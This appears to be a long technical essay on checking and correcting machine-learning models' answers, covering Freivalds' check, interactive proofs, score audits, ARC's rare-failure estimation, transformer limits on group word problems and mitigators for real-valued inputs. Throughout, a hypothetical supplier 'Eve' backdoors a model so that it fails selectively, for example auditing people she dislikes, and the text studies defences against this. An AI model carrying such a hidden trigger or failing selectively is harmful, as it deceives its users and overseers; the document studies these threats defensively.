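In Freivalds' check, the user tests a claimed product *C* of matrices *A* and *B* by drawing a random list *r* of 1,000 remainders and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites it as a randomised test with a known chance of exposing a false claim. If *C* is wrong, the two results agree with probability at most 1/101. Repeating the check with a new random list lowers the probability of accepting a wrong product to at most 1/10,201. Each check takes about three million multiplications, while ordinary matrix multiplication takes a billion.

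The self-corrector splits both matrices at random, as Warmbrand's corrector splits two numbers. Each round makes four calls and is right at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over 50 rounds, or 200 calls, fails with probability at most 1.2 × 10^-4.

When the program gets a pair wrong, the check rejects the product, and running the program again gives the same wrong product, while the self-corrector gives the right one. But the check is just as reliable if the program is wrong on 90% of pairs or if nobody has measured its accuracy, and the self-corrector has no guarantee in either case.

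A user with both tools can run the corrector one round at a time and stop at the first result that passes two comparisons. This takes at most five calls on average, instead of 200, and returns a wrong product at most about once in 40,000 times.

A proof system requires right answers to have proofs that are easy to check. Unlike a self-reduction, it does not require the answers at different inputs to be related, or the model's queries to match any test distribution. NP-complete problems are therefore good candidates when the answer is yes, even though they are unlikely to have a non-adaptive self-reduction.

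When the answer is no, there is no known short proof, but there is an interactive one. Every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof, as Paradise, one of the method's inventors, notes in the MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models* (2026). But the honest prover may need exponential time, and a fast model presumably can't learn to act as that prover. Amit and colleagues point to narrower families of problems where the honest prover runs in polynomial time. One family contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and very small depth can solve. For these, the verifier's running time is nearly proportional to the length of the input.

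Soundness also does not stop a supplier from choosing who gets a refusal. For example, the IRS might check a proof that each filing is honest and audit every filing without a valid one. Eve could not get a fraudulent filing cleared, but she could build a model that gives invalid proofs for people she dislikes, so that they are all audited. A secure mitigator would prevent this, because its answers hardly depend on which model Eve delivers.

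### When nobody can write the verifier

The IRS has no such verifier, because nobody can formally define an honest filing in a way that a program could check from the filing alone. This is the main objection to self-proving models. Even where verifiers exist, current methods train a separate model for each target function.

Mathematics is the most favourable case, and Paradise's practical examples include models that write proofs for the proof checkers Lean and Coq. The checker can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the user's question.

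Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train the verifier as well. This is meant for tasks such as deciding whether a program meets a description in ordinary English, which no standard verification tool can handle. Their verifier learns from labelled examples how to question a stronger model. They want to minimise its largest error over all inputs, but during training they can measure only its largest error on the examples they have. A learned verifier therefore raises the original problem again, since a good record on examples doesn't establish soundness on every input.

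Game theory does not fully close this gap. In an earlier design by other researchers, the prover sends the verifier a single message, and under certain restrictions the stable outcomes of the game correspond to valid proof systems. Hammond and Adam-Day show that without those restrictions, an outcome can be stable without being a valid proof system, or be a valid proof system without being stable.

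Another option is to use an existing language model as the verifier, without further training. *Trust but Verify* (2026) takes this approach and claims that the verdicts can help separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, but it does not claim formal soundness. Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on two sets of very hard questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

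Zhang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a human verifier who makes mistakes. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model replies. For example, if a conference schedule violates at least one of its *J* requirements, an organiser who checks one requirement at random will pick a violated one with probability at least 1/*J*. Given bounds on this chance and on the person's errors, the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever strategy the model uses.

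More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the model replies adequately and the reviewer checks correctly in 99% of rounds, a true claim passes all 20 rounds about 82% of the time and all 100 rounds about 37% of the time. The reviewer must also be able to break the task into checks with known error rates, which is hard for a judgement about fraud.

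### Proving a score to an auditor

Interactive proofs can also reduce the number of evaluations needed to verify a model's average score. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, September 2026) describes protocols in which a model's owner proves a claimed score to an auditor who does not trust the owner. To tell apart two scores that differ by *g*, an auditor needs on the order of 1/*g*² evaluations when working alone, but only on the order of 1/*g* with the owner's help.

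The simplest version works by spot checks. Suppose the owner claims 90% accuracy, and the auditor wants to reject any model at or below 88%. The auditor draws about 60,000 random questions, and the owner reports which ones the model answers correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model with 90% accuracy is very unlikely to score below 89.5% on these questions, and a model with 88% accuracy or less is very unlikely to score above 88.5%. The auditor therefore requires a reported score of at least 89.5%. To pass, an owner whose model scores 88.5% or less must lie about at least 1% of the questions. The auditor regrades 299 of them at random and finds a lie with 95% probability.

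The auditor still has to collect all 60,000 questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this when the questions are fresh samples from the world and the score is well away from 0% and 100%. If a public program generates the questions from random numbers, the auditor needs to generate only on the order of 1/*g* questions, but the score then describes the model's accuracy on artificial data.

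Disagreement between graders also limits the protocol. If the owner's and the auditor's graders disagree completely on 1% of questions and agree on the rest, the protocol works only for gaps larger than two percentage points. Such disagreements are common when the score measures safety or cultural appropriateness.

A self-corrector or mitigator requires a minimum average score, and these protocols could help a customer confirm it. They save little when the required error rate is close to zero, because the rule of three then needs only about 3/ε questions. All of these protocols let the owner prove something only about the average, not about a particular answer.

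### Estimating rare failures from the weights

A customer who accepts rare failures needs to know how rare they are. Confirming an accuracy of 99.999% by random testing takes about 300,000 questions without an error. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that several capable language models failed systematically on arithmetic word problems, with some versions of a problem causing many more errors than others. By concentrating on the versions most likely to fail, they could estimate the failure rate with up to 156 times fewer runs of the model than uniform sampling needed. This method helps only if the evaluator can find where failures are concentrated, and Eve's secret key prevents that.

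The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit behind the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues, wants to analyse a network's weights to estimate how often its outputs would be catastrophic, without waiting for a failure to appear. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions to hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10^-18. Random testing would need about 10^18 trials to find this out, but someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million trials in total.

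The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. ARC therefore needs a reliable way to find and describe the structure of a real network.

ARC states its aim as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, there should be an estimator that takes the weights and an explanation of their structure, where the explanation is at most a constant factor longer than the weights. The estimator should calculate the network's average output in the time 1/ε² random trials take, with no more squared error than those trials would have. An explanation could meet this requirement by stating the average, so ARC also requires the estimator to do well over a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

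The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it means the estimator must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2^*n* possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2^*n* unless it had an explanation for why the other outputs should also be 1. The rule is meant for networks that behave well on every input anyone has tried but would fail badly on others.

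The clearest success so far is with multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random weights and random inputs. ARC's estimator starts from known statistics of the inputs, such as their means and covariances, and calculates approximate statistics layer by layer up to the output. In a newer account of its research, ARC reports that the estimator, averaged over random choices of the weights, reaches a given accuracy with less computation than random sampling. ARC also has an algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating the size of a region bounded by random planes. For networks with trained weights, ARC has reported only partial results, for two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer.

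Trained networks are the ones that matter, and ARC says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which the estimator has to use structure of this kind. It calls continued failure there "a huge red flag". Obfuscation may also prevent someone who sees only the finished weights from recovering their structure. ARC proposes to watch training and record structure as it forms, and would consider even a doubling of the training cost small. Recording structure this way would help a developer, but not the IRS, which receives a finished model from Eve and has not seen the training.

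ARC also needs a description of real users' inputs and a reliable definition of catastrophe. Even a perfect estimate would be an average over some distribution of inputs. At a failure rate of 10^-18, about 18 of the 2^64 possible 64-bit inputs would still cause a failure. ARC plans to search for input distributions that maximize the estimated failure rate, while training the model to lower it. A thorough enough search would amount to a worst-case test, but ARC has not shown that such a search is feasible.

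### Limiting what an error can do

We can use a known error rate to estimate how many failures will occur, but not how serious they will be. A medical system's mistake might be a typing error in a discharge note or a recommendation to take 100 times the right dose. Some proposed training methods come with proofs that, under certain assumptions, a model will be honest in all but a fraction ε of cases. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks whether we can restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases. It also asks whether theory could bound the largest possible harm, given assumptions about an adversary's power.

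The IRS could restrict the model in this way by letting it clear a filing only if less than $10,000 of tax is at stake, and sending the rest to human auditors. If the model wrongly cleared 0.1% of a million such filings, the loss would be at most $10 million. The $10,000 limit per filing holds whatever Eve put in the model. The total is less certain, because tax evaders who know the model's weak spots can submit more of the filings it gets wrong, and a model that could fail selectively might do so in the costliest cases.

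AISI therefore also asks how to keep the error rate at ε after deployment. Continuing to train a model on the cases it encounters can reduce the effect of a changing distribution, but AISI points out that this bounds only the average loss, so individual errors can still occur. AISI also wants researchers to study other ideas, such as letting a system decline cases on which it has low confidence and correcting its proposed actions before it carries them out.

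These are open questions, and the agenda offers no theorem or experiment that answers them. The main objection is that people must set a restriction without knowing which decisions are wrong, so it also blocks good ones. Someone must also know in advance how much harm each permitted action could cause. That is easy for a tax bill with a dollar limit, but much harder for a system that writes software or gives medical advice.

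## A test on transformers: multiplying long sequences of group elements

Researchers have trained transformers to multiply long sequences of permutations, a task with an exact random self-reduction. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this reduction to prove a limit on how well a transformer can do the task without writing out its reasoning, then measures how well transformers actually do it.

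### Groups and their word problems

A finite group is a finite set with a rule for multiplying any two of its members. The rule must be associative, so (*ab*)*c* = *a*(*bc*). The set must contain an identity *e*, with *eg* = *ge* = *g* for every member *g*, and each *g* must have an inverse *g*⁻¹ with *gg*⁻¹ = *g*⁻¹*g* = *e*. The remainders modulo *p* form a group in which "multiplying" means adding. The ways to rearrange a row of cards form another, in which *gh* means doing *g* and then *h*.

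The order of multiplication can matter. Suppose three cards are in the order ABC. Let *s* swap the first two positions and *t* the last two. Doing *s* and then *t* gives BAC and then BCA, while doing *t* and then *s* gives ACB and then CAB.

The input to a group's word problem is a sequence *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ of its elements, and the answer is their product *g*₁*g*₂…*g*ₙ. The main group in the paper is A₅, which contains the 60 rearrangements of five objects that you can make with an even number of swaps. A random guess is therefore right about 1.7% of the time.

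### Randomising the sequence

The corrector draws *n* + 1 members *h*₀, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ of the group, independently and uniformly, and replaces each *g*ᵢ with

*z*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ₋₁⁻¹*g*ᵢ*h*ᵢ.

The corrector then runs the program on the new sequence. In the product of that sequence, every *h*ᵢ except *h*₀ and *h*ₙ is next to its own inverse and cancels, which leaves *h*₀⁻¹(*g*₁…*g*ₙ)*h*ₙ. The corrector multiplies the program's output by *h*₀ on the left and *h*ₙ⁻¹ on the right to recover the original product.

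For the sequence *s*, *t*, suppose the random members are *h*₀ = *t*, *h*₁ = *s* and *h*₂ = *st*. The new sequence is then *z*₁ = *tss* = *t*, since doing the same swap twice changes nothing, and *z*₂ = *stst*, which has the same effect as *ts*. The right reply is *t* · *ts* = *s*. The corrector computes *h*₀ · *s* · *h*₂⁻¹ = *tsts*, which has the same effect as *st*, the product of the original sequence.

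The new sequence is uniformly distributed over all 60^*n* possible sequences, whatever the original was. For any fixed *h*₀ and any sequence *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, exactly one choice of the other random members produces that sequence, because *h*ᵢ must equal *g*ᵢ⁻¹*h*ᵢ₋₁*z*ᵢ.

Each round needs only one query, and queries from different rounds are independent. A program that recorded its calls could defeat the two-query corrector for multiplication modulo *p*, but here its records would reveal only the length of the original sequence.

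### From a score to a guarantee

On any sequence, a round is right with probability equal to the program's accuracy on uniform sequences. Repeating the rounds and taking a majority vote therefore gives a worst-case guarantee whenever that accuracy is above 50%, whereas a two-query reduction needs accuracy above 75%. Bringing the failure bound to exp(−9) or lower takes 29 rounds at 90% accuracy and 450 rounds at 60%.

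The right answer can still win the most votes when the program's accuracy is below 50%. The program's reply equals *ε* times the right product of the new sequence, where *ε* is the identity *e* if the reply is right. The corrector's result is *h*₀*εh*₀⁻¹ times the right answer to the original question. Since *h*₀ is random and independent of the query, this turns *ε* into a random member of its conjugacy class, the set of all elements of the form *hεh*⁻¹. The identity is alone in its class, so right replies stay right. The other 59 members of A₅ fall into classes of 12, 12, 15 and 20, so even a program that always makes the same mistake has its wrong votes spread evenly over at least 12 answers. The right answer is therefore the most likely single result whenever the accuracy is above 1/13, or 7.7%.

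At still lower accuracies, some wrong answers may be more common than the right one. The proof by He and colleagues handles this by using the pattern of the errors. The factor *h*₀*εh*₀⁻¹ has the same probability distribution for every original sequence, so the corrector can store a table of how often each of the factor's 60 possible values occurs. After many rounds, it uses the table to predict the results for each of the 60 possible answers, and returns the answer whose prediction best fits the actual results.

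Only one answer can fit well. If two did, shifting the table by some *u* other than *e* (multiplying each entry's label by *u*) would leave it almost unchanged. The table gives equal frequencies to members of the same conjugacy class, so shifting it by any conjugate of *u*, or by a product of several conjugates, would also leave it almost unchanged. Because A₅ is a simple group, every member is a product of conjugates of *u*, so all 60 entries would be close to 1/60. But the entry for *e* is the program's accuracy, which is above 1/60 by assumption.

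The method therefore works for any accuracy that exceeds 1/60 by at least one over a polynomial in *n*, and the number of rounds it needs is also polynomial in *n*. It is a tool for proofs, and the number of rounds can be enormous. For *n* = 32 and 5% accuracy, the formula in the proof gives nearly a trillion rounds if one of the formula's constants is set to 60, the paper's simple upper bound for it.

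### Less depth, more work

Preparing a query takes 2*n* multiplications and recovering the answer takes two more, while multiplying the original sequence directly takes *n* − 1. For *n* = 128, that is 258 multiplications per round, compared with 127 for the direct method. If work is measured in multiplications, the corrector breaks the rule of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, and a user would do better to multiply the sequence directly.

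The corrector does save depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Each *z*ᵢ depends on only three known elements, so with enough processors the whole query is ready after two steps, however long the sequence is. All the rounds can run at the same time, so if a program has a fixed depth, its corrected version does too. Multiplying the sequence directly in parallel means multiplying neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes 7 steps for 128 elements and 20 for a million.

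### A ceiling on answers without a chain of thought

A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that if the transformer stores its numbers with on the order of log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens, a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can simulate this pass. The circuit may use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs, and the problems such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. The class NC¹ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth grows like log *n*. Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem of A₅ is among the hardest in NC¹. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no family of TC⁰ circuits multiplies every sequence of A₅ elements correctly.

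He and colleagues run the self-correction argument in reverse, as cryptographers do to argue that breaking a typical message is hard. Suppose shallow circuits scored noticeably above 1/60 on long uniform sequences. The corrector would turn them into shallow circuits that are right on every sequence with high probability. With enough rounds, the chance of error on each sequence falls below 60^−*n*, so a single choice of the random numbers works for all 60^*n* sequences, and a designer could build that choice into the circuit. This would contradict a slightly stronger form of the conjecture, which covers every sufficiently large *n*.

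So the accuracy of a transformer that answers in one pass, or in any fixed number of passes, must fall towards 1/60 as the sequences get longer, however developers train it. A chain of thought, the text a model writes before answering, can avoid this limit because each token adds another pass. The limit also follows from a 2013 theorem by Miles and Viola, who used a similar randomisation.

The limit depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, though many open questions of this kind have recently been settled. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes several new lower bounds from OpenAI and Anthropic, including a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which implies that no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits compute the permanent. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced an answer for TC⁰ and NC¹. A proof that the two classes are equal would remove the limit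 but would not affect the corrector.

A similar limit, which doesn't depend on a conjecture, applies to transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits. A theorem of Håstad implies that such a transformer can do barely better than 50% at computing the parity of long random bit strings.

The ceiling for A₅ also depends on the test distribution. He and colleagues consider tests in which nearly every sequence has at most three elements other than *e*. A shallow circuit can pick out those elements and multiply them, so it scores nearly 100%, even though, under the conjecture, no shallow circuit solves every sequence. The corrector cannot repair this circuit because it queries the circuit on uniformly random sequences, in which about 59 out of 60 elements differ from *e*.

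### What trained transformers do

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, with two, four or eight layers, and tested them on 10,000 new uniform sequences. Some models learned to write out the running products *g*₁, *g*₁*g*₂, *g*₁*g*₂*g*₃ and so on before answering. Others had to answer in a single pass, but were trained with the correct running product as the target at every position.

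The experiments used three groups besides A₅. Z₆₀ consists of the remainders modulo 60 under addition. Each member of A₄ × Z₅ pairs an even rearrangement of four objects with a remainder modulo 5. S₅ contains all 120 rearrangements of five objects. A shallow circuit can compute whether a product in S₅ is even or odd by counting the odd factors, and then guess among the 60 rearrangements of that parity, so the ceiling for S₅ is twice the guessing rate. The table shows the results for four-layer models that answered in a single pass, on sequences of 128 elements.

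| Group | Guessing | Ceiling for long sequences | Accuracy without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₆₀ | 1.7% | 100% | about 100% |
| A₄ × Z₅ | 1.7% | 100% | about 25% |
| S₅ | 0.8% | 1.7% | about 1.7% |
| A₅ | 1.7% | 1.7% | about 1.7% |

On A₅, models with more layers stayed accurate on longer sequences. Accuracy collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four, while the eight-layer models were still right on 88.6% of 64-element sequences. On longer inputs, the two-, four- and eight-layer models could follow the running product for about 8, 30 and 110 elements. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns a transformer of fixed depth as *n* grows. At any single length, a large enough circuit could store all the answers.

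The theory predicts the contrast between Z₆₀ and A₅, but a low score can also mean that training failed. A shallow circuit could multiply sequences in A₄ × Z₅ correctly every time, yet the models learned only part of the product and guessed among the four remaining candidates. Models trained with only the final answer as a target did no better than guessing on any of the four groups, even on sequences of eight elements from Z₆₀.

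Models that wrote out every running product answered correctly on 100.0% of A₅ sequences at every length up to 128. Replacing the written products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the rate expected from guessing. Models trained further with reinforcement learning on 32-element sequences scored 71% to 80% with their chain of thought and fell to the guessing rate without it.

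However, the drop was just as complete on Z₆₀, where the ceiling is 100%, so it shows that these models rely on their written products but not that they had no alternative. Models trained to write only every second running product stayed at the guessing rate on A₅. The obstacle was presumably training, because each step then requires multiplying two new elements into the previous product, which is easy for a shallow circuit.

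The researchers also gave the A₅ problem to models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models from 2025. The prompt gave the 60 elements of the group names such as "Upright-North", described the sequence as rotations of an object, and listed the effect of each rotation it used. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The largest model, tested on 200 sequences of each length, was right on 62% of sequences with four elements, 37% with six, 29% with eight and 4% with sixteen. When filler replaced the reasoning, no model scored above 3% at any length.

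He and colleagues had expected little or no drop on Z₆₀ and A₄ × Z₅, but the models' accuracy fell to about the guessing rate there too. The models apparently work through the sequence step by step on all three groups and never use the shortcuts that Z₆₀ and A₄ × Z₅ allow. These results therefore fit the ceiling on A₅ but are a weak test of it.

### Self-correction of trained networks

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that puts a self-corrector around a trained network and measures the accuracy of the corrected answers. He and colleagues use their self-corrector only in the proof.

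The closest recent work is theoretical. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers an evaluator whose benchmark questions may have been in the model's training data. The model could have memorised their answers while computing a different function everywhere else. The evaluator therefore uses a self-corrector to work out the answer to each benchmark question from the model's replies at fresh random inputs, and compares this corrected answer with the known one. The evaluator also checks how often the model's direct answers agree with the corrected ones on fresh inputs, which requires no labels.

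For tasks where the true answer is a parity of *d* bits, Talwar proves that, with high probability, this gives an estimate of the error rate that is not too low. The estimate is at most a constant multiple of the true rate, plus a margin proportional to a chosen α. The number of labelled examples needed grows roughly in proportion to *d*/α². The evaluator still works if a fraction α of the labels are wrong, even though such noise makes the parity hard to learn.

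Engineers have used self-correctors on ordinary programs. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) applies the formula *P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*) to protect programs from attacks on the device that runs them. Erata and colleagues point out that their reductions allow self-correcting versions of the sigmoid, a function that many networks compute internally. These would correct errors in computing the sigmoid, but not any wrong answers the network has learned.

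Researchers have trained networks on modular arithmetic, where exact reductions exist. *SALSA* (2022) trained transformers to multiply by a fixed secret number modulo *q*, with high accuracy for *q* up to 22 bits. Training took between 10*q* and 50*q* examples for a task with only *q* possible inputs, so a lookup table would have done as well. The transformers in *Machine learning for modular multiplication* (2024) did not reach perfect accuracy on held-out examples. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), a one-layer transformer learned the complete multiplication table modulo *n*. An evaluator can check every entry in such a table, so no corrector is needed.

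Adding several numbers modulo *q* is a better candidate for an experiment. A network in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) reached 89.1% accuracy at adding eight numbers modulo 31, after training on 100,000 examples, out of about 850 billion possible inputs. The task is the word problem of a group, so the corrector can replace each number *x*ᵢ with *x*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ₋₁ + *h*ᵢ and make one query per round. If the network has that accuracy on uniform inputs, a vote over 31 rounds would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times on every input. The same number of rounds would be enough for an eight-layer model that is right on 88.6% of 64-element sequences from A₅.

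Qwen3-32B was right on only 29% of eight-element sequences, but that is still well above 1/13. If the figure is accurate for uniform sequences, choosing the most common result from about 500 rounds would also fail less than once in 10,000 times. Each round would take 18 multiplications to prepare and decode, while solving the problem directly takes seven.

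## Real-valued inputs and the loss of precision

In the groups and finite fields of the earlier examples, every answer is exact, and combining an input with a random element always gives another valid input. Many models instead take a list of real numbers, such as measurements or pixel brightnesses, and return a number that is only roughly right. A corrector for such a model has to keep its queries inside the region where someone has measured the model's accuracy, and limit how much small errors grow when it combines the answers.

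Goldwasser and colleagues construct local mitigators for this case. An input is a point in *n*-dimensional space, drawn uniformly from a bounded convex region (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points). The region has to be bounded because there is no uniform distribution over all of space. The model may be wrong by any amount on a small fraction of inputs but must be within a tolerance δ₀ on the rest. For every input, the mitigator must then, except with negligible probability, return an answer within a larger tolerance δ₁ of the canonical function, which is the linear function or polynomial that the true labels nearly follow.

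### Why the two-query formula fails

If *f* is linear, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*u*) + *f*(*x* − *u*) for any *u*. When the arithmetic is modulo a prime and *u* is chosen uniformly, the queries *u* and *x* − *u* are each uniform. For real inputs in a bounded region, *u* can still be uniform, but the distribution of *x* − *u* depends on *x*, which the adversary chose, and *x* − *u* may fall outside the region.

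In high dimensions, *x* − *u* nearly always falls outside the domain. For example, if *x* is halfway between the centre and the surface of the unit ball in 100 dimensions, and *u* is uniform over the ball, then *x* − *u* lies outside the ball about 99 times in 100. The model's score does not measure its answers there.

Redrawing *u* until *x* − *u* lands inside the ball does not help. Both queries then fall in the overlap between the ball and a copy of it centred at *x*, and this overlap is only about 1.1% of the ball's volume. Eve could corrupt the model throughout the overlap, lowering its accuracy by about one percentage point, and she would then control every reply.

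### Two uniform points on a line with *x*

Goldwasser and colleagues use a method they call correlated sampling. It finds two points that lie on a straight line with *x* and are each uniform over the region:

1. Draw a point *u* uniformly from the region.
2. Extend the segment from *x* through *u* until it meets the boundary, and call its length *t*.
3. Draw a number *V* uniformly between 0 and 1, and let *u*′ be the point on this segment at distance *tV*^(1/*n*) from *x*.

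The second point can't be uniform along the segment, as the unit ball shows. Let *x* be the centre, so that every segment is a radius of length 1. A ball of radius *r* has *r*^*n* times the volume of the unit ball, so a uniformly random point is within distance *r* of the centre with probability *r*^*n*. Differentiating gives the density of the distance, *nr*^(*n*−1), which is heavily concentrated near 1. In 100 dimensions, half of the volume is further than 0.993 from the centre, and the probability of landing within 0.5 of it is 2^−100, or about 10^−30.

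A point drawn uniformly along the radius would land within 0.5 of the centre half the time. Eve could corrupt the model's answers throughout that inner ball without measurably changing the model's score, and about half of the second queries would then land there.

The same calculation works for any *x* in any bounded convex region. In a narrow cone of directions from *x*, the volume within distance *r* of *x* grows like *r*^*n* until the cone reaches the boundary. The mistaken intuition comes from picturing a thin tube of constant width around the line instead of a thin cone. Goldwasser and colleagues relate this to the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, in which conditioning on an event of probability zero, such as a random point lying exactly on a given line, can give different answers depending on how one approaches the limit.

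### Linear functions

Along the segment, a linear function (plus a constant) is a straight-line graph, so its values at two points determine its value at *x*. If *u* and *u*′ are at distances *r* and *r*′ from *x*, then

*f*(*x*) = (*r* *f*(*u*′) − *r*′ *f*(*u*)) / (*r* − *r*′).

The formula is exact, but it magnifies errors in the replies. If the distances are 0.99 and 0.98, which is typical for 100 dimensions when *x* is the centre of the ball, the formula becomes 99*f*(*u*′) − 98*f*(*u*). If the two replies are off by *e* in opposite directions, the result is then off by 197*e*. This happens because the mitigator extrapolates from two points that are close together to *x*, which is far from both. The gap between the two points is usually around 1/*n* of their distance to *x*, so the error grows roughly in proportion to *n*.

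The mitigator discards any round in which the multiplier *r*/(*r* − *r*′) exceeds 4*n* in absolute value. Each round is kept with probability at least 1/8. The mitigator then takes the median of the remaining results, because a corrupted reply can be off by any amount and a few enormous values would badly distort an average.

The theorem requires the model to be within δ/20*n* of the labels on at least 99% of inputs, and the labels to be equally close to some linear function. The answer is then within δ of that linear function at every *x*. After 320*s* rounds, the probability of failure is at most 4e^(−*s*), so 3,840 rounds reduce it to about one in 40,000. For example, if a model estimates a tax bill from 100 numbers and is within $1 on 99% of uniformly drawn inputs, the theorem guarantees an answer within $2,000 on every input.

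The mitigator uses no labelled examples, and its number of queries does not depend on *n*, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to *n*. The customer still needs labelled examples to check the model's accuracy. By the rule of three, about 300 test items, all within the tolerance, confirm the 99% figure. A customer with 300 accurate labels could probably fit a function of 100 variables directly, since it has only 101 coefficients. With 10,000 variables, 300 labels are still enough for the check but far too few to fit the function.

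### Control within the margin of error

Eve can still choose where the answer falls within the margin of δ. Goldwasser and colleagues offer two remedies.

The simpler one is to add a random amount to the answer and then round it. Suppose the mitigator's answer is within $5 of the canonical one. The customer adds a random amount between $0 and $100 and rounds down to a multiple of $100. Doing this to the canonical answer, with the same random amount, gives a different result only if a rounding boundary falls between the two sums, which happens at most 5% of the time. Eve therefore has at most a 5% chance of affecting the result, apart from the mitigator's negligible chance of failure. The rounded answer is less precise and may be off by up to $105.

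The other remedy applies when the noise in the true labels is benign, that is, independent of the input, symmetric around zero and rarely large. Eve can then shift the answer systematically only by making the model's errors grow or shrink with distance from *x*. Clean labelled examples reveal this pattern because they too are uniform over the region. The mitigator compares the model's replies with the labels on some examples, computes the shift that such errors would cause, and subtracts it from results based on other examples. The corrected results are spread symmetrically around the true value at *x*.

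The mitigator splits the results into batches, takes the median of each batch and averages the medians. The standard estimator instead takes the median of batch averages. It fails here because up to a third of the results may be wildly wrong. If a third are, a batch of two or more will probably contain at least one of them, which could ruin its average.

The expected answer is then exactly right at every *x*, so Eve can make the answers more variable but cannot shift their average. The error also grows more slowly with *n*. An error of δ/*n* on most points becomes δ/*n*^(1/10) at *x* instead of a multiple of δ, using about √*n* ln *n* labelled examples. However, the theorem's formula reaches this rate only above about 10^51 variables, so the lack of bias is the more useful part of the result.

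### Polynomials

For a polynomial of degree *d*, the mitigator draws *d* + 1 points on the segment, each uniformly distributed over the region, and interpolates to find the value at *x*. This differs from the line method for finite fields only in how the points are chosen. Over the real numbers, however, every reply has a small error, and interpolation can amplify these errors enormously.

Take *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, with *x* at the centre of the unit ball and the three points at distances 0.995, 0.99 and 0.98 from it. The interpolation formula multiplies the replies by about 12,936, −19,502 and 6,567. These multipliers add up to 1 because the formula must reproduce constant functions, but errors of size *e* in the replies can change the result by about 39,000*e*.

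The proof has to allow for points that are even closer together. It shows that, with probability at least 5/6, every pair is separated by at least 1/(40*nd*²) of the segment's length. A bound on the inverse of the interpolation equations then limits the growth in error to a factor of order

(80*nd*²)^*d*.

For *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, this is 32,000², or about 10^9. With the remaining constant included, the model must be within about 2.4 × 10^−10 of the labels to guarantee an error of at most 1 at *x*. If the answers are around 1 and the customer wants them to within 0.01, the model must be accurate to 2.4 × 10^−12. Numbers in the common 32-bit format are about 10^−7 apart near 1, so a network that outputs such numbers could not meet this requirement for general labels, however well it is trained.

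The actual loss of precision is probably smaller than in the proof, because the median needs only somewhat more than half of the rounds to be good, and typical rounds like the one above lose much less. But even a factor of 39,000 is a large loss for a learned model.

The other requirements are mild. The model may be wrong by any amount on up to 1/(20*d*) of inputs, which is 2.5% for degree 2. Each round makes *d* + 1 queries, and the number of rounds does not depend on *n*. The mitigator again needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a quadratic function of 100 variables directly means determining 5,151 coefficients.

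In 2023, Arora, Bhattacharyya and three co-authors published a self-corrector for real polynomials that works for unknown input distributions. It assumes that the program is close to a polynomial at every point. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, this assumption rules out backdoors, and nobody can test it efficiently. The error in that method can also grow by a factor exponential in a power of *n*, compared with roughly *n*^*d* here for fixed *d*.

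### Two polynomials that differ only near the centre

A better method might reduce the loss of precision, but some loss is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues show this with two polynomials on the unit ball, for any even degree *d*. One is zero everywhere, and the other is

*h*(*x*) = (1 − |*x*|²)^(*d*/2),

where |*x*| is the distance from the centre. At the centre, *h* is 1, so the two polynomials differ by 1 there. But nearly all of the ball's volume is close to the surface, where *h* is almost zero. The fraction of the ball on which *h* is at least *n*^(−*d*/4) is (1 − 1/√*n*)^(*n*/2), which is at most e^(−√*n*/2).

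For *n* = 100, this fraction is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The polynomials are therefore within 0.1 of each other on 99.5% of the ball when *d* = 2, and within 0.0001 on the same 99.5% when *d* = 8.

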